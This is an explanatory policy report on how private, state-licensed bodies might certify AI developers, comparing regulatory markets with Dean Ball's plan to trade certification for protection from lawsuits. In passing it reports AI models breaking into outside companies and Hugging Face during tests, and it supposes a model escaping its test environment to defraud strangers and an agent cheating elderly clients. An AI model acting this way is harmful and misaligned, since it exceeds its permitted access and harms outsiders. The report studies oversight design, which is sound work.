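# Multi-stakeholder regulatory organisations for AI: joint rules, model testing and liability protection

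## What these organisations are and what they offer developers

A multi-stakeholder regulatory organisation (MRO) is a private body that a government authorises to write safety standards for artificial intelligence and to certify companies or their models against them. Certification gives a company a legal benefit, usually some protection against lawsuits by people who have been harmed. Most of the proposals are American, and in many of them joining is voluntary. They differ considerably on who writes the rules, who does the testing, who pays and how large the legal benefit is.

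Multi-stakeholder regulatory organisations are a middle course between two older approaches, government regulation and self-regulation. A government can set up an agency that writes the rules, inspects companies and punishes violations, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, or it can let companies police themselves. The United States is closer to self-regulation for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan calls the regulation that applies before any harm occurs "anemic".

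Self-policing leaves companies to decide what to disclose. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out that the public knew of the July 2026 hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found out otherwise. Andrew Freedman has an interest in the outcome, as he co-founded Fathom, a non-profit that promotes MROs in state legislatures. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill Fathom sponsored, reports that Fathom considers itself one of the few bodies able to qualify as an MRO. The point about disclosure still holds, though a voluntary scheme would only provide information about the companies that joined it.

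### Four jobs

Every scheme has to assign four jobs. The first is to set a goal, such as stopping a chatbot from giving useful help to fraudsters. The second is to turn that goal into a technical standard that specifies which tests to run, how many attempts to make and what failure rate to accept. The third is to run the tests on the model. The fourth is to punish failure by withdrawing a certificate, imposing a fine or letting a lawsuit go ahead.

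A traditional agency can set the outcomes, write the technical criteria, test the models and punish violations itself. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the government sets the outcomes after hearing from the public, and licensed private bodies write the technical criteria and test the models of companies that volunteer. To punish violations, the private bodies withdraw certificates from models that no longer meet the standard, and the part of government that grants the licences, the licensing authority, withdraws them from bodies that lose their independence from the industry.

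Setting the goal and writing the standard are harder to separate than this division suggests. "Little help to swindlers" means little until somebody decides whether a model may comply with one fraudulent request in a hundred or one in ten thousand. That number is a large part of the policy, so a legislature that delegates the technical standard also delegates some of the goal.

The authority's remaining control is the licence, but its power to revoke one is mostly theoretical unless it can recognise bad work. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) asks how a state attorney general would gain the technical knowledge to tell when a licensed body's methods are out of date.

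### MRO, IVO and SRO

The term MRO comes from California's SB 813, a 2025 bill. The bill defined an MRO as a body that the attorney general had designated as an MRO and that carried out the listed functions, although the name suggests a board with seats for many groups. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called the definition circular.

By October 2025 Fathom was preparing to take a revised proposal to several states, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* calls the certifying body by a new name, independent verification organisation (IVO). The new term means much the same thing as "regulatory organisation", but emphasises outside assessment rather than rule-making.

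An industry funds a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which makes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency. The usual model is FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. An IVO, by contrast, has to be independent of the companies it certifies, and in Fathom's design several IVOs compete for those companies' business. A developer that fails one IVO's tests loses a certificate and the benefits attached to it but can go on selling its models, whereas a brokerage that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public.

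The legal article *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes self-regulation as ranging from voluntary codes to organisations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and sanctions. It treats antitrust law as the main constraint, because rivals who agree on common rules may be restraining competition. All these arrangements are forms of co-regulation, in which government and private bodies share responsibility for making and enforcing rules.

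### Why the idea appeals

Government agencies have trouble hiring people who understand frontier models because pay scales are rigid and recruitment is slow. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Ball (2025) mentions this problem but emphasises money and equipment more, because the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts recruited well. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls on AI chips. It has outdated computer systems and too little funding, even though its task has often had bipartisan support in Congress. Ball expects private money to be easier to find.

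Statutes also go out of date quickly. Lawmakers have tended to use a measurable threshold to define which models a law covers. Developers then began making "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. According to Ball, many existing thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A private body could respond to such a change by rewriting its tests within weeks.

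Freedman, in *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, cites the American railways as a precedent. They agreed on standard time zones in 1883, 35 years before the federal government made the zones law. The comparison is a bit generous to private rule-making, because every railway gained from keeping the same time as its neighbours, whereas an AI developer may well gain from an easier safety test than its rivals face.

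Then there is the matter of who knows what. Developers understand their own models far better than regulators, courts or academics do. Ramakrishnan expects injured people to have difficulty even finding expert witnesses, because many outside specialists once worked for the developers and may still hold shares in them, and because independent testers depend on the companies' goodwill for access. (An IVO would be recruiting from the same small pool.)

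Lawsuits can make this worse. A company that looks hard for dangers in its own model may produce evidence for a future plaintiff, so the prospect of being sued discourages it from looking and from telling anyone what it finds. This supports offering legal protection in exchange for outside scrutiny. As Haykel describes the theory, a company with immunity has less reason to hide its practices. Ramakrishnan starts from the same problem but wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with officials or independent firms empowered to check that they do.

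Companies worry about juries. In an interview with MeriTalk, Freedman described a jury having to judge a developer on "all the things you did and didn't do 10 years ago". Ball adds that courts have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and that plaintiffs go after the richest defendant, who may not be the one most to blame. But he also reports that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so juries decide few of them, and that reforms since the 1980s, such as caps on some kinds of damages, seem to have made the system more predictable.

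### What a lawsuit against a developer involves

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others, which the injured person enforces by suing. In the United States it is mostly state law, developed by judges case by case, and it applies to AI developers without any new statute. The most important form here is negligence, which requires a person or company to pay for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The level of caution the court expects is called the standard of care. Courts sometimes impose strict liability, which requires even a careful defendant to pay, but Ramakrishnan finds that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers at present.

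Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to write messages that appear to come from a pensioner's bank, and she sends him $50,000. He disappears, and she sues the company that built the chatbot. To win, she has to prove that the company owed her a duty, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her loss.

The pensioner's claim may fail on duty. Everyone has a general duty to take care not to injure other people or damage their property, but negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives an example that looks stronger than her case. If a developer carelessly released an AI sales agent that defrauded a customer, the customer would still have no negligence claim under the orthodox rule. He thinks courts should extend the duty to cover such cases. Suppose the court in the pensioner's state accepts a wider duty and her suit continues.

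The court next decides whether the developer breached its duty, which depends on whether a reasonable developer would have tested whether the chatbot helps with fraud, trained it to refuse, and watched for accounts that send out hundreds of fake bank messages. Courts look at precedent, expert opinion and industry custom. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that, in general, falling short of an industry safety standard is strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations is necessary but not sufficient to escape liability. There is still very little precedent for general-purpose AI. One of the first prominent cases, over a teenager's use of a Character.AI chatbot, survived an early attempt to have it dismissed, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and a settlement doesn't set a standard of care that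 later courts can apply.

The pensioner must also show that the developer's carelessness caused her loss. This is hard in practice because fraud victims may never learn that an AI system was involved. It is also hard in law, because a criminal's act can break the chain of causation if the developer could not have foreseen it. Developers' public warnings about misuse make it harder for them to argue that such acts were unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree, as they have over whether gun manufacturers must pay for shootings.

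Ball thinks suits of this kind should not succeed. Nobody can sue the telephone company because a swindler used the telephone, and he regards AI as a similar platform, with too many possible misuses for any provider to answer for. The comparison has some merit, but the chatbot wrote the swindler's words, while a telephone line only carries them. Ball also acknowledges that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

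### What a certificate does to the lawsuit

If the chatbot held a valid certificate when the swindler used it, the outcome of the pensioner's suit depends on the reward the legislature chose. A safe harbour is any rule that protects those who meet stated conditions from some or all liability, and it can take several of the forms below.

| Legal reward, strongest first | Effect on the pensioner's suit |
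|---|---|
| Immunity | The court dismisses it without asking whether the developer was careful. |
| Affirmative defence | The developer has to prove that it held the certificate. Once it does, it wins, even against good evidence of carelessness. |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the developer took reasonable care. The pensioner can still win by proving otherwise. |
| Admissible but inconclusive evidence | The jury hears about the certificate and decides how much it counts. |
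| No effect | The suit goes on as if the certificate did not exist. |

The top two protections are more alike than their names suggest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an affirmative defence as an "immunity shield", because certification at the time of the injury would have defeated every claim for personal injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The pensioner could still dispute the certificate itself, such as whether it covered the version of the model that the swindler used. That argument could be worth making because developers adjust their models almost every week.

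Immunity can be narrower than it appears in the table. Ball's version covers harm from misuse by other people, as in the pensioner's case, but developers lose it if they act recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would not cover damage done by a model that escaped from the developer's own systems. Haykel suggests protecting developers only against claims from their customers, in which case the pensioner, who never used the chatbot, could still sue.

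He also suggests a cap on damages, which would protect developers most in a catastrophe. Ball considers giving developers full protection only for harm below some size, for example $500 million in property damage. That would shield them from ordinary claims but leave them exposed to catastrophic ones.

The argument against strong liability protection is that lawsuits compensate victims and the threat of being sued gives companies a reason to be careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity removes this incentive and leaves injured people to bear losses that others caused. Giving certified companies protection therefore makes sense only if certification produces more care than the threat of a lawsuit. Haykel doubts that the science of AI reliability is mature enough yet for a certificate to replace that threat.

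A rebuttable presumption gives a developer limited extra protection, because the plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness. Its value depends on how much evidence the statute requires to overturn it. It could also block rules that would make a plaintiff's case easier, such as Ramakrishnan's proposal that a model's flagrant misbehaviour should be enough by itself to put the case before a jury. Ball accepts a presumption as a fallback but thinks some companies might then choose not to join.

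A statute that only makes certification admissible as evidence would hardly change the law. Courts commonly let juries treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care, but not as conclusive proof, and they would probably treat a certificate from a licensed body similarly without a statute. The statute would give the developer certainty that the jury will hear about the certificate.

A certificate that has no effect in court may still be worth its price if customers trust it, and Fathom treats tort protection as an extra that a state may add. Even without that protection, if most of the industry comes to follow the standard behind the certificate, a plaintiff suing a developer that did not join can cite the standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

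## Regulatory markets: competing private regulators licensed by the state

The idea of a regulatory market, in which the state licenses several private regulators that compete with each other, comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), when Clark worked at OpenAI, and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which a law journal published in its final form in 2026. Such a scheme would regulate Anthropic, so Clark has a stake in how strict it is.

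*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that legislators can't write detailed technical requirements for AI quickly enough, so they leave the details to private standards bodies that don't answer to voters. For some products this is harmless. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for riverboat steam boilers in 1836, everyone agreed that the boilers should be kept from exploding. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination by hiring software, and Hadfield and Clark think governments that voters can remove should decide such questions.

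### How the market works

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a ceiling on the share of fraudulent payments that a bank's AI system approves, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences by showing that their methods would achieve the outcome. The government licenses several of them.
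3. Every company in the field has to sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services. The private regulator can then impose technical requirements on the company and, if the government authorises it, collect fines.
4. A company can switch to another licensed regulator. The government may have to cap market shares and make companies' data easy to transfer, or there will be nowhere to switch to.
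5. The government audits the results, for example by sampling transactions from all the banks that one private regulator oversees. It can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Because developers must buy the services of a private regulator, the government doesn't have to offer them protection from lawsuits to make them join. A company that satisfies its regulator is in good standing with the government, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes penalising companies that have no regulator. The design doesn't require a change to tort law, so injured people could still sue as they do now.

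Joining is optional in Fathom's version, as it is in Ball's plan to exchange certification for protection from lawsuits. A legislature must therefore make joining worthwhile, and the size of the reward limits how strict the private regulators can be. If certification saves a developer $10 million a year in legal costs and meeting the standard costs $15 million, the developer will stay out unless certification also wins it enough business to cover the difference. If the law required developers to buy a private regulator's services, it would have to spend the $15 million or leave the market. Developers whose models would do worst in the tests also have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

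### Why competition might improve testing, or weaken it

Hadfield's main argument for a market is that nobody yet knows how to test frontier models well. Drug regulators can rely on the established science of clinical trials. The equivalent for AI is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, but its methods are largely improvised and change with each generation of models. Better methods will take years of expensive research. A market would let their inventors profit, which could attract venture capital and persuade engineers to leave AI companies and start testing firms. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments could match this even if they hired the same engineers, because public employers offer little reward for taking technical risks.

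This is also why Hadfield wants several private regulators instead of a single one with a monopoly, like FINRA.

Hadfield and Clark write that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because the licence fixes the quality that each has to reach. This works only to the extent that the government can measure quality. If it can't tell a regulator that catches 90% of dangerous models from one that catches 60%, developers will move to the laxer one, which is cheaper to run and easier to satisfy, and the stricter one will have to relax its tests or lose its customers. Competition then pushes quality down to the lowest level that the government can't distinguish from the required one.

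Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that a government able to second-guess the private regulators' technical judgments would have much less reason to outsource the work.

Hadfield argues that judging results takes less expertise than working out how to achieve them. A transport department can count crashes without knowing how to build a self-driving car. A private regulator that loses its licence loses its entire business, and the government can realistically revoke a licence because the regulator's customers can switch to a competitor. Competitors also have a reason to report cheating. These arguments are decent where the results are easy to count.

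Hadfield and Clark add that a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. This argument is much less persuasive for frontier models, which only a handful of companies build. There might be as many regulators as developers, and each regulator could depend on one or two customers. Hadfield and Clark accept that a field with only two or three companies would struggle to support a competitive market.

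They also accept that governments may neglect oversight. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

### Measuring fraud and measuring catastrophe

Regulatory markets are well suited to controlling bank fraud. Suppose the government allows one fraudulent payment in every thousand that a bank approves, and auditors examine 100,000 payments from the clients of each private regulator. A regulator that just meets the limit will have about 100 frauds in its sample, and one that allows twice as much fraud will have about 200. Chance will rarely move either figure by more than 30, so the auditors can tell the two regulators apart within months. They would still have to allow for undetected fraud and for banks whose customers attract more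 fraudsters, but banks keep good records.

Fraud committed with a chatbot is harder to count, because the developer sees the conversation but not the victim's loss. Government staff could pose as fraudsters and record how often the chatbot helps them. This would produce plenty of data on the chatbot's behaviour, but it would not measure how much money victims lose.

Track records are almost useless for judging how well private regulators prevent rare catastrophes. For biological weapons, Hadfield suggests the outcome that an AI model should not make a terrorist group more likely to develop one than it would be with existing tools. If a careful regulator's clients had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack, and a careless one's clients had a 1 in 100 chance, the careful regulator would have a 99.5% chance of a clean record after five years and the careless one a 95% chance.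 The government would have about a 95% chance of seeing two clean records, and it could see a difference only after an attack had happened.

Hadfield and Clark's own example deals with this by replacing the count with expert judgment. A group of government-appointed experts would license red-teaming companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model can resist the best available attempts to extract help with a biological weapon. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and reassess the companies frequently, at least at first. They would be judging the companies' methods, although Hadfield and Clark describe this as oversight of outcomes. The government would therefore need much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

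A government that licensed private regulators would probably need less expertise than an agency that invented every test and ran it on every model. Its experts could also attack models that a private regulator had passed, which would produce evidence about the regulator's work before any disaster. A successful attack would prove that the regulator had missed something, but an attack might fail only because the government's experts weren't good enough.

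Even harm that has already happened can take months to appear in the data. Freedman and Hadfield describe how Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. Anthropic discovered the break-ins months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

### A game-theoretic model of the market

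A government could also try to encourage private regulators to be strict by changing how it pays them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this with 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. Being high-quality costs one extra unit of money and, in the main example, gives the regulator a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. Low-quality regulators catch none.

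The companies see what their regulator has chosen and then race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as one that does it, but has a 60% chance of losing the prize to a disaster. If its regulator catches it, the company has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company. Each company always does safety work, never does it, or does it only when its regulator is high-quality. Over time, regulators and companies copy their most successful peers, and occasionally one tries something different.

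Bova and colleagues concentrate on what they call the dilemma zone, where companies left to themselves would skip safety even though they would be better off overall if they were all safe. They compare two kinds of government payment. Under a bounty, a regulator receives 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. Under what they call a vigilant incentive, every regulator receives 1.2 units but has to give the money back if it failed to catch an unsafe company. Putting their numbers into their formulas gives these profits for a regulator:

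| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is high-quality | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. A good regulator deters companies from unsafe behaviour, so under a bounty it has no one to catch and loses the money it spent on quality. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because the regulator still catches no one and collects nothing. Regulators learn to stop investing in quality, and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe.

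Under the vigilant incentive, the high-quality regulator earns 0.2 and the low-quality one earns nothing. In general, the payment must exceed *k* / (1 − *p*²), where *k* is the extra cost of quality and *p* is the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company anyway. Here *k* is 1 and *p* is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough. Many regulators in the dilemma zone then choose high quality, and most of the companies there become safe. Some lapses remain because, if companies drift into always being safe, a regulator earns more by choosing low quality, as the top row shows, and unsafe conduct can then return.

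In this model, a government agency with the same 60% detection rate does better on safety because it always regulates thoroughly and so eliminates unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market because the agency also slows companies down when risk is low and speed is valuable, whereas private regulators stop investing in those cases and leave the companies alone.

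The preference for the regulatory market over the agency depends heavily on who is harmed in a disaster. In the basic model, only the company that causes the disaster is harmed. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders worth 20% of the benefit of having the new AI early, excessive regulation is no longer much of a concern, and much of the argument for the market should no longer apply.

Bova and colleagues' model can't show whether developers would tend to choose lenient regulators, because it matches companies with regulators and has the government supply the payments that reward quality. It also leaves out collusion and capture, and assumes that the government can force every company to take part. The 60% detection rate is roughly the one that works best in the model, but nobody knows what rate a real private regulator would achieve.

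They also assume that the government always finds out when a low-quality regulator has missed something. If the government discovers only a fraction *d* of the failures, a low-quality regulator in the bottom row keeps 1.2 × (1 − *d*) on average, against 0.2 for a high-quality one. High quality is then more profitable only if the government discovers more than 83% of failures. If it discovers 10%, the payment must exceed 10 units, instead of 1, to make high quality more profitable. A government might discover more than 83% of failures for bank fraud. For biological weapons it could go years without discovering any, so the vigilant incentive would be weakest where a mistake would do the most harm.

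### Hadfield's position in 2025 and 2026

Hadfield has supported both voluntary and compulsory versions. In 2025 she signed *The Merits of SB 813*, an open letter from Hinton, Bengio and colleagues praising California's bill for a voluntary scheme as the best-designed model so far. At the time, the bill offered certified developers immunity from some lawsuits. In her 2026 article, she still proposes making the purchase of regulatory services compulsory, and accepts that the whole scheme depends on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators. She expects private regulators to be no more prone to capture than public agencies, and possibly less, because they can lose their licences and don't depend on politicians for their budgets.

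In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (June 2026), Hadfield backed a federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, partly because it would draw money and talent into "the measurement science we lack". In August she and Freedman supported the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. They argued that much of the necessary talent already works at independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research, but that these testers lack a system that requires and rewards their work.

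Hadfield wants governments to create the market before the science is ready because she expects the market to pay for the science. The first licences would then go to firms whose methods nobody can properly check. Her separate 2023 proposal would help somewhat. It would require developers to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose in confidence how they trained and tested them and what risks they know of. The officials who run the register would build expertise, although most of their information would still come from the developers.

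## Dean Ball's plan to exchange certification for protection from lawsuits

Ball's plan of April 2025 would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they chose to join a private regulatory body. These bodies would hold government licences and compete for developers' business, as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, which Ball counts among his main inspirations. Hadfield and Clark, however, would require developers to buy a private regulator's services.

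Ball wrote the paper as a fellow of Fathom, and later advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Fathom could seek a licence under such a plan. When he published a plain-language version in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he disclosed that Fathom might pursue state legislation on the subject. He also said that he had not drafted or reviewed any bill. California's SB 813, which The Dispatch describes as the first bill to put private AI governance into legislative text, offered developers a similar exchange.

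### The commission and the private bodies

A legislature would create a commission to license the private bodies. In a federal version, some seats would go to officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress and the president would fill the rest, ideally with academics and other outsiders. A state commission could include the state's attorney general and the heads of its public research universities. The commission would judge applicants on their technical ability and their independence from the industry. It would periodically audit the bodies it licensed, investigate suspected negligence and revoke licences.

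It would have no broad power to write rules. Ball worries that a central regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and teachers. They might, for example, demand that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with their work. He thinks technology companies have been much less inclined to lobby for rules that keep out their rivals.

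This restriction gives the private bodies more freedom than Hadfield's design. In her scheme the government sets a measurable outcome, while Ball's commission would only check that a body can hold developers to "an elevated standard of care" against physical injury and loss of property. The body would decide how often a chatbot may comply with fraudulent requests. Ball suggests that lawmakers could set numerical targets later, once there is enough data on real incidents.

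Developers that opt in would receive a certificate covering the whole company, including its security, its research practices and the models it uses internally or sells. Ball prefers this to certifying models one at a time because models change so often. It would also spare courts most arguments over which version of a model was certified. But each private body would audit its clients only once a year, and a developer could change its models dozens of times between audits. Ball expects private bodies to use automated tests and AI agents to monitor compliance during the year, although his plan doesn't require them to.

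The regulatory organisations would have to hire some of their staff from the companies they oversee. As safeguards, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in developers, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and capping the proportion of employees with an industry background. An employee who sells their shares but hopes to return to a developer in two years would still have a conflict of interest. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to one of Ball's later posts, discusses independent verification organisations under a heading that includes "Illusions of Independence".

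Ball's closest working example is London's Alternative Investment Market, a stock market for smaller companies. To list there, a company has to hire a private "nominated adviser", which checks that the company meets the rules and reports breaches to the exchange. The advisers compete for clients, as Ball's certifiers would. But Ball's plan is voluntary, so a developer could sell its models without a certificate.

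### What the shield covers

The paper proposes that certification protect a developer from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. For example, a pensioner swindled by someone using a certified company's chatbot would lose her suit against the company unless it had acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse. Her lawyers would presumably allege gross negligence, so certification wouldn't end every suit at the start.

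Under Ball's plan, a certified developer could still face claims based on civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a secure test environment and starts defrauding strangers on the internet. The shield would likewise not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

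It is less clear whether the shield applies when a model injures its own user. Many of the lawsuits so far concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged people to kill themselves. Ramakrishnan treats this as malfunction rather than misuse, and the shield as worded in Ball's paper probably wouldn't cover it. The version in Hyperdimensional is broader and protects certified developers from "all tort liability" in the state, which would include these suits.

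A reader of Hyperdimensional asked about a certified start-up whose AI agent gives financial advice to elderly people and cheats them out of millions of dollars. Ball answered that the result would depend on who deployed the agent, and that such an egregious failure would probably point to malfeasance by the developer, which would then lose its protection. This seems optimistic, because a model can pass sensible tests and still behave terribly in a situation nobody tested. The elderly clients would then bear the loss.

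### The argument for the shield

Ball bases his comparison with the telephone company on how the law treats companies whose technologies the rest of the economy depends on. An electricity company, for example, has to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball thinks the law protects such companies because their products have too many uses to police through lawsuits, and because statutes and regulation handle the resulting harms better.

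Ball thinks the problem is worse for AI, because negligence depends on what a developer could reasonably have foreseen, and nearly everything people do involves intelligence. He imagines a world in which humans are still apes until one finds a spring whose water gives apes full human intelligence. The finder fences off the spring and sells the water. Ball asks whether the seller should be liable for everything that anyone does with human intelligence from then on.

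The thought experiment is a good argument against making developers pay for every misuse, but negligence law only requires them to take reasonable care. Courts can also rule that a defendant had no duty at all. Ramakrishnan mentions rulings that car dealers need not check that customers have valid driving licences. He agrees with Ball that a developer shouldn't have to pay merely because somebody its model taught to code became a thief. The water seller also can't watch what each customer does with the water, whereas a developer that runs its own chatbot can look for fraud and close accounts.

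Ball's more practical argument is that if lawsuits produce the first safety standards, judges and juries with no particular expertise will write them, and the standards will cover whatever came up in the first few cases. He fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by far more than a month while it competes with China. But since so few tort cases reach trial, years of uncertainty seem more likely than a sudden bad rule. Such uncertainty would still be expensive. In the 1980s, according to Ball, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to buy insurance because the liability system had become so unpredictable.

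Lawsuits are also an inefficient way to compensate people. By the estimates Ball cites, victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A federal programme for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% to victims. But Ball's plan has no compensation fund. The pensioner would receive nothing from the developer and would have to pursue the swindler, who has disappeared.

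Liability can encourage secrecy as well. In Hyperdimensional, Ball describes a developer that discovers an unlikely but serious danger that outside researchers have missed. If a fix would be very expensive, the developer may say nothing so that it can later argue in court that the harm wasn't foreseeable. A shield would remove this reason for silence but might create another, because a developer that told its certifier about the danger could have to pay for the fix. The certification rules would therefore have to require developers to report such discoveries or lose their certificates.

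### How the shield affects joining and safety

The size of the legal benefit affects both whether a developer joins and how much it spends on safety. For example, a hypothetical developer expects to pay an average of $20 million a year in liability, and certification would cost it $15 million a year in fees and extra work. It would join in return for a full shield, which saves the whole $20 million, but not for a rebuttable presumption that halves its liability and so saves only $10 million.

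Then the developer's engineers find a further precaution that costs $3 million a year and would cut expected liability from $20 million to $12 million. Without any shield, the developer buys the precaution because it saves $8 million. Under the presumption, it would still save $4 million, so the developer would buy it too. Under the full shield, it would save the developer nothing in court, so the developer has no legal reason to buy it unless the certifier's standard requires it.

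The table gives the developer's total yearly cost, including certification, liability and the precaution, at two prices for certification.

| Developer's choice | Certification at $15m | Certification at $5m |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stay out, no precaution | $20m | $20m |
| Stay out, with precaution | $15m | $15m |
| Full shield, no precaution | $15m | $5m |
| Full shield, with precaution | $18m | $8m |
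| Presumption, no precaution | $25m | $15m |
| Presumption, with precaution | $24m | $14m |

When certification costs $15 million, the developer will stay out if the standard requires the precaution. Joining and taking the precaution costs $18 million, while staying out and taking it costs $15 million. If the certifier drops the requirement, joining costs the same as staying out, but a developer that joins has no reason to take the precaution.

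Cheaper certification eases this conflict. If certification costs $5 million, the developer gains by joining under the full shield, even if the standard requires the precaution. It also gains slightly by joining under the presumption, and it then buys the precaution to reduce its own liability. The presumption is enough to attract this developer whenever certification costs less than $6 million, so a legislature that could lower the cost of certification would need to give away less legal protection.

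The example ignores the harm that certification itself prevents. If the testing and security work behind the certificate prevents more than $8 million of harm a year, the public is safer with a certified developer that skips the precaution than with an uncertified one that takes it. The example also assumes that an uncertified developer would pay for all the harm it causes. In practice many victims would never win a case, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers less reason to take precautions than these figures suggest.

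A liability shield in one state would be worth much less than a national one. If a tenth of the developer's expected liability arises under that state's law, full protection there saves $2 million, which doesn't justify spending $15 million. Ball would prefer a federal law, but he expects states to copy each other and the same private bodies to work in all of them. Until other states followed, the first state to act would still have little to offer developers.

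Ramakrishnan suggests using liability in the opposite direction. A legislature could impose extra damages on developers that wrongfully injure someone and had not hired credible independent investigators. Suppose it tripled damages for unaudited developers and gave audited ones no protection from lawsuits, and an audit still cost $15 million. The developer in the example would pay $39 million if it took the precaution but skipped the audit, and $30 million if it did both, so it would do both. Injured people would keep their right to sue. But developers would probably oppose this plan because it would leave them worse off than they are now, whereas Ball can describe his as "all upside" for them.

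### Would the commission revoke a licence?

Ball recognises that developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To deter this, he proposes that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer that certifier covers loses its protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong.

Hyperdimensional gives the example of two invented developers, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, which both use a certifier known for being lax. Ganthropic releases a model with a well-known weakness that it could have fixed at some expense, and an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. Investigators find that the certifier had secretly agreed to overlook some of Ganthropic's failings. The certifier loses its licence, and both developers lose their protection from lawsuits. BlopenAI can find another certifier, but Ganthropic may struggle to.

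The threat of a certifier losing its licence is weak if BlopenAI can switch to another quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lax certifier saves BlopenAI $5 million a year but has a 10% chance each year of losing its licence. If BlopenAI's expected liability without protection is $20 million a year, and it needs two months to find a new certifier, the gap would add about $3.3 million in expected liability. Multiplied by the 10% chance, that is about $330,000 a year, far less than the $5 million saved, so BlopenAI should stay with the lax certifier unless it fears for its reputation.

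If developers can't switch certifiers quickly, the threat of revoking a certifier's licence is severe, but the commission will be reluctant to carry it out. Two or three of the largest developers could easily share a certifier, and revocation would expose all of them to lawsuits at once. Ball designed the threat to deter developers from choosing a lax certifier, but the more of them choose one, the more disruption revocation would cause, and the safer they would feel in choosing it.

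Ball told a reader of Hyperdimensional that revocation is "a really expensive thing for a state to do" and that the harm would have to be quite bad before a state did it. He thinks this gives certifiers a reason to concentrate on major harms. It probably does, but a mediocre certifier would face little risk of revocation.

Threats of smaller penalties would be more credible. The commission could fine a certifier or stop it from taking new clients, but Ball's paper proposes neither. A certifier can withdraw protection from a single developer, although it may lose a customer by doing so. The commission could also give innocent clients six months to find another certifier before their protection ended. This grace period would make the commission more willing to act against a bad certifier, but it would also give clients less reason to avoid one.

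Another weakness is that a certifier which loses its licence loses only future income, which may not matter much to people who run one for a few profitable years. A legislature could make each certifier deposit money that it would forfeit for negligent work and that would go to compensate victims. It could also require certifiers to publish their methods and results, so that outsiders could spot lax work before a disaster. But large deposits would keep out small newcomers and non-profits, and certifiers would have to withhold details that could help an attacker.

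### Objections to relying on certification

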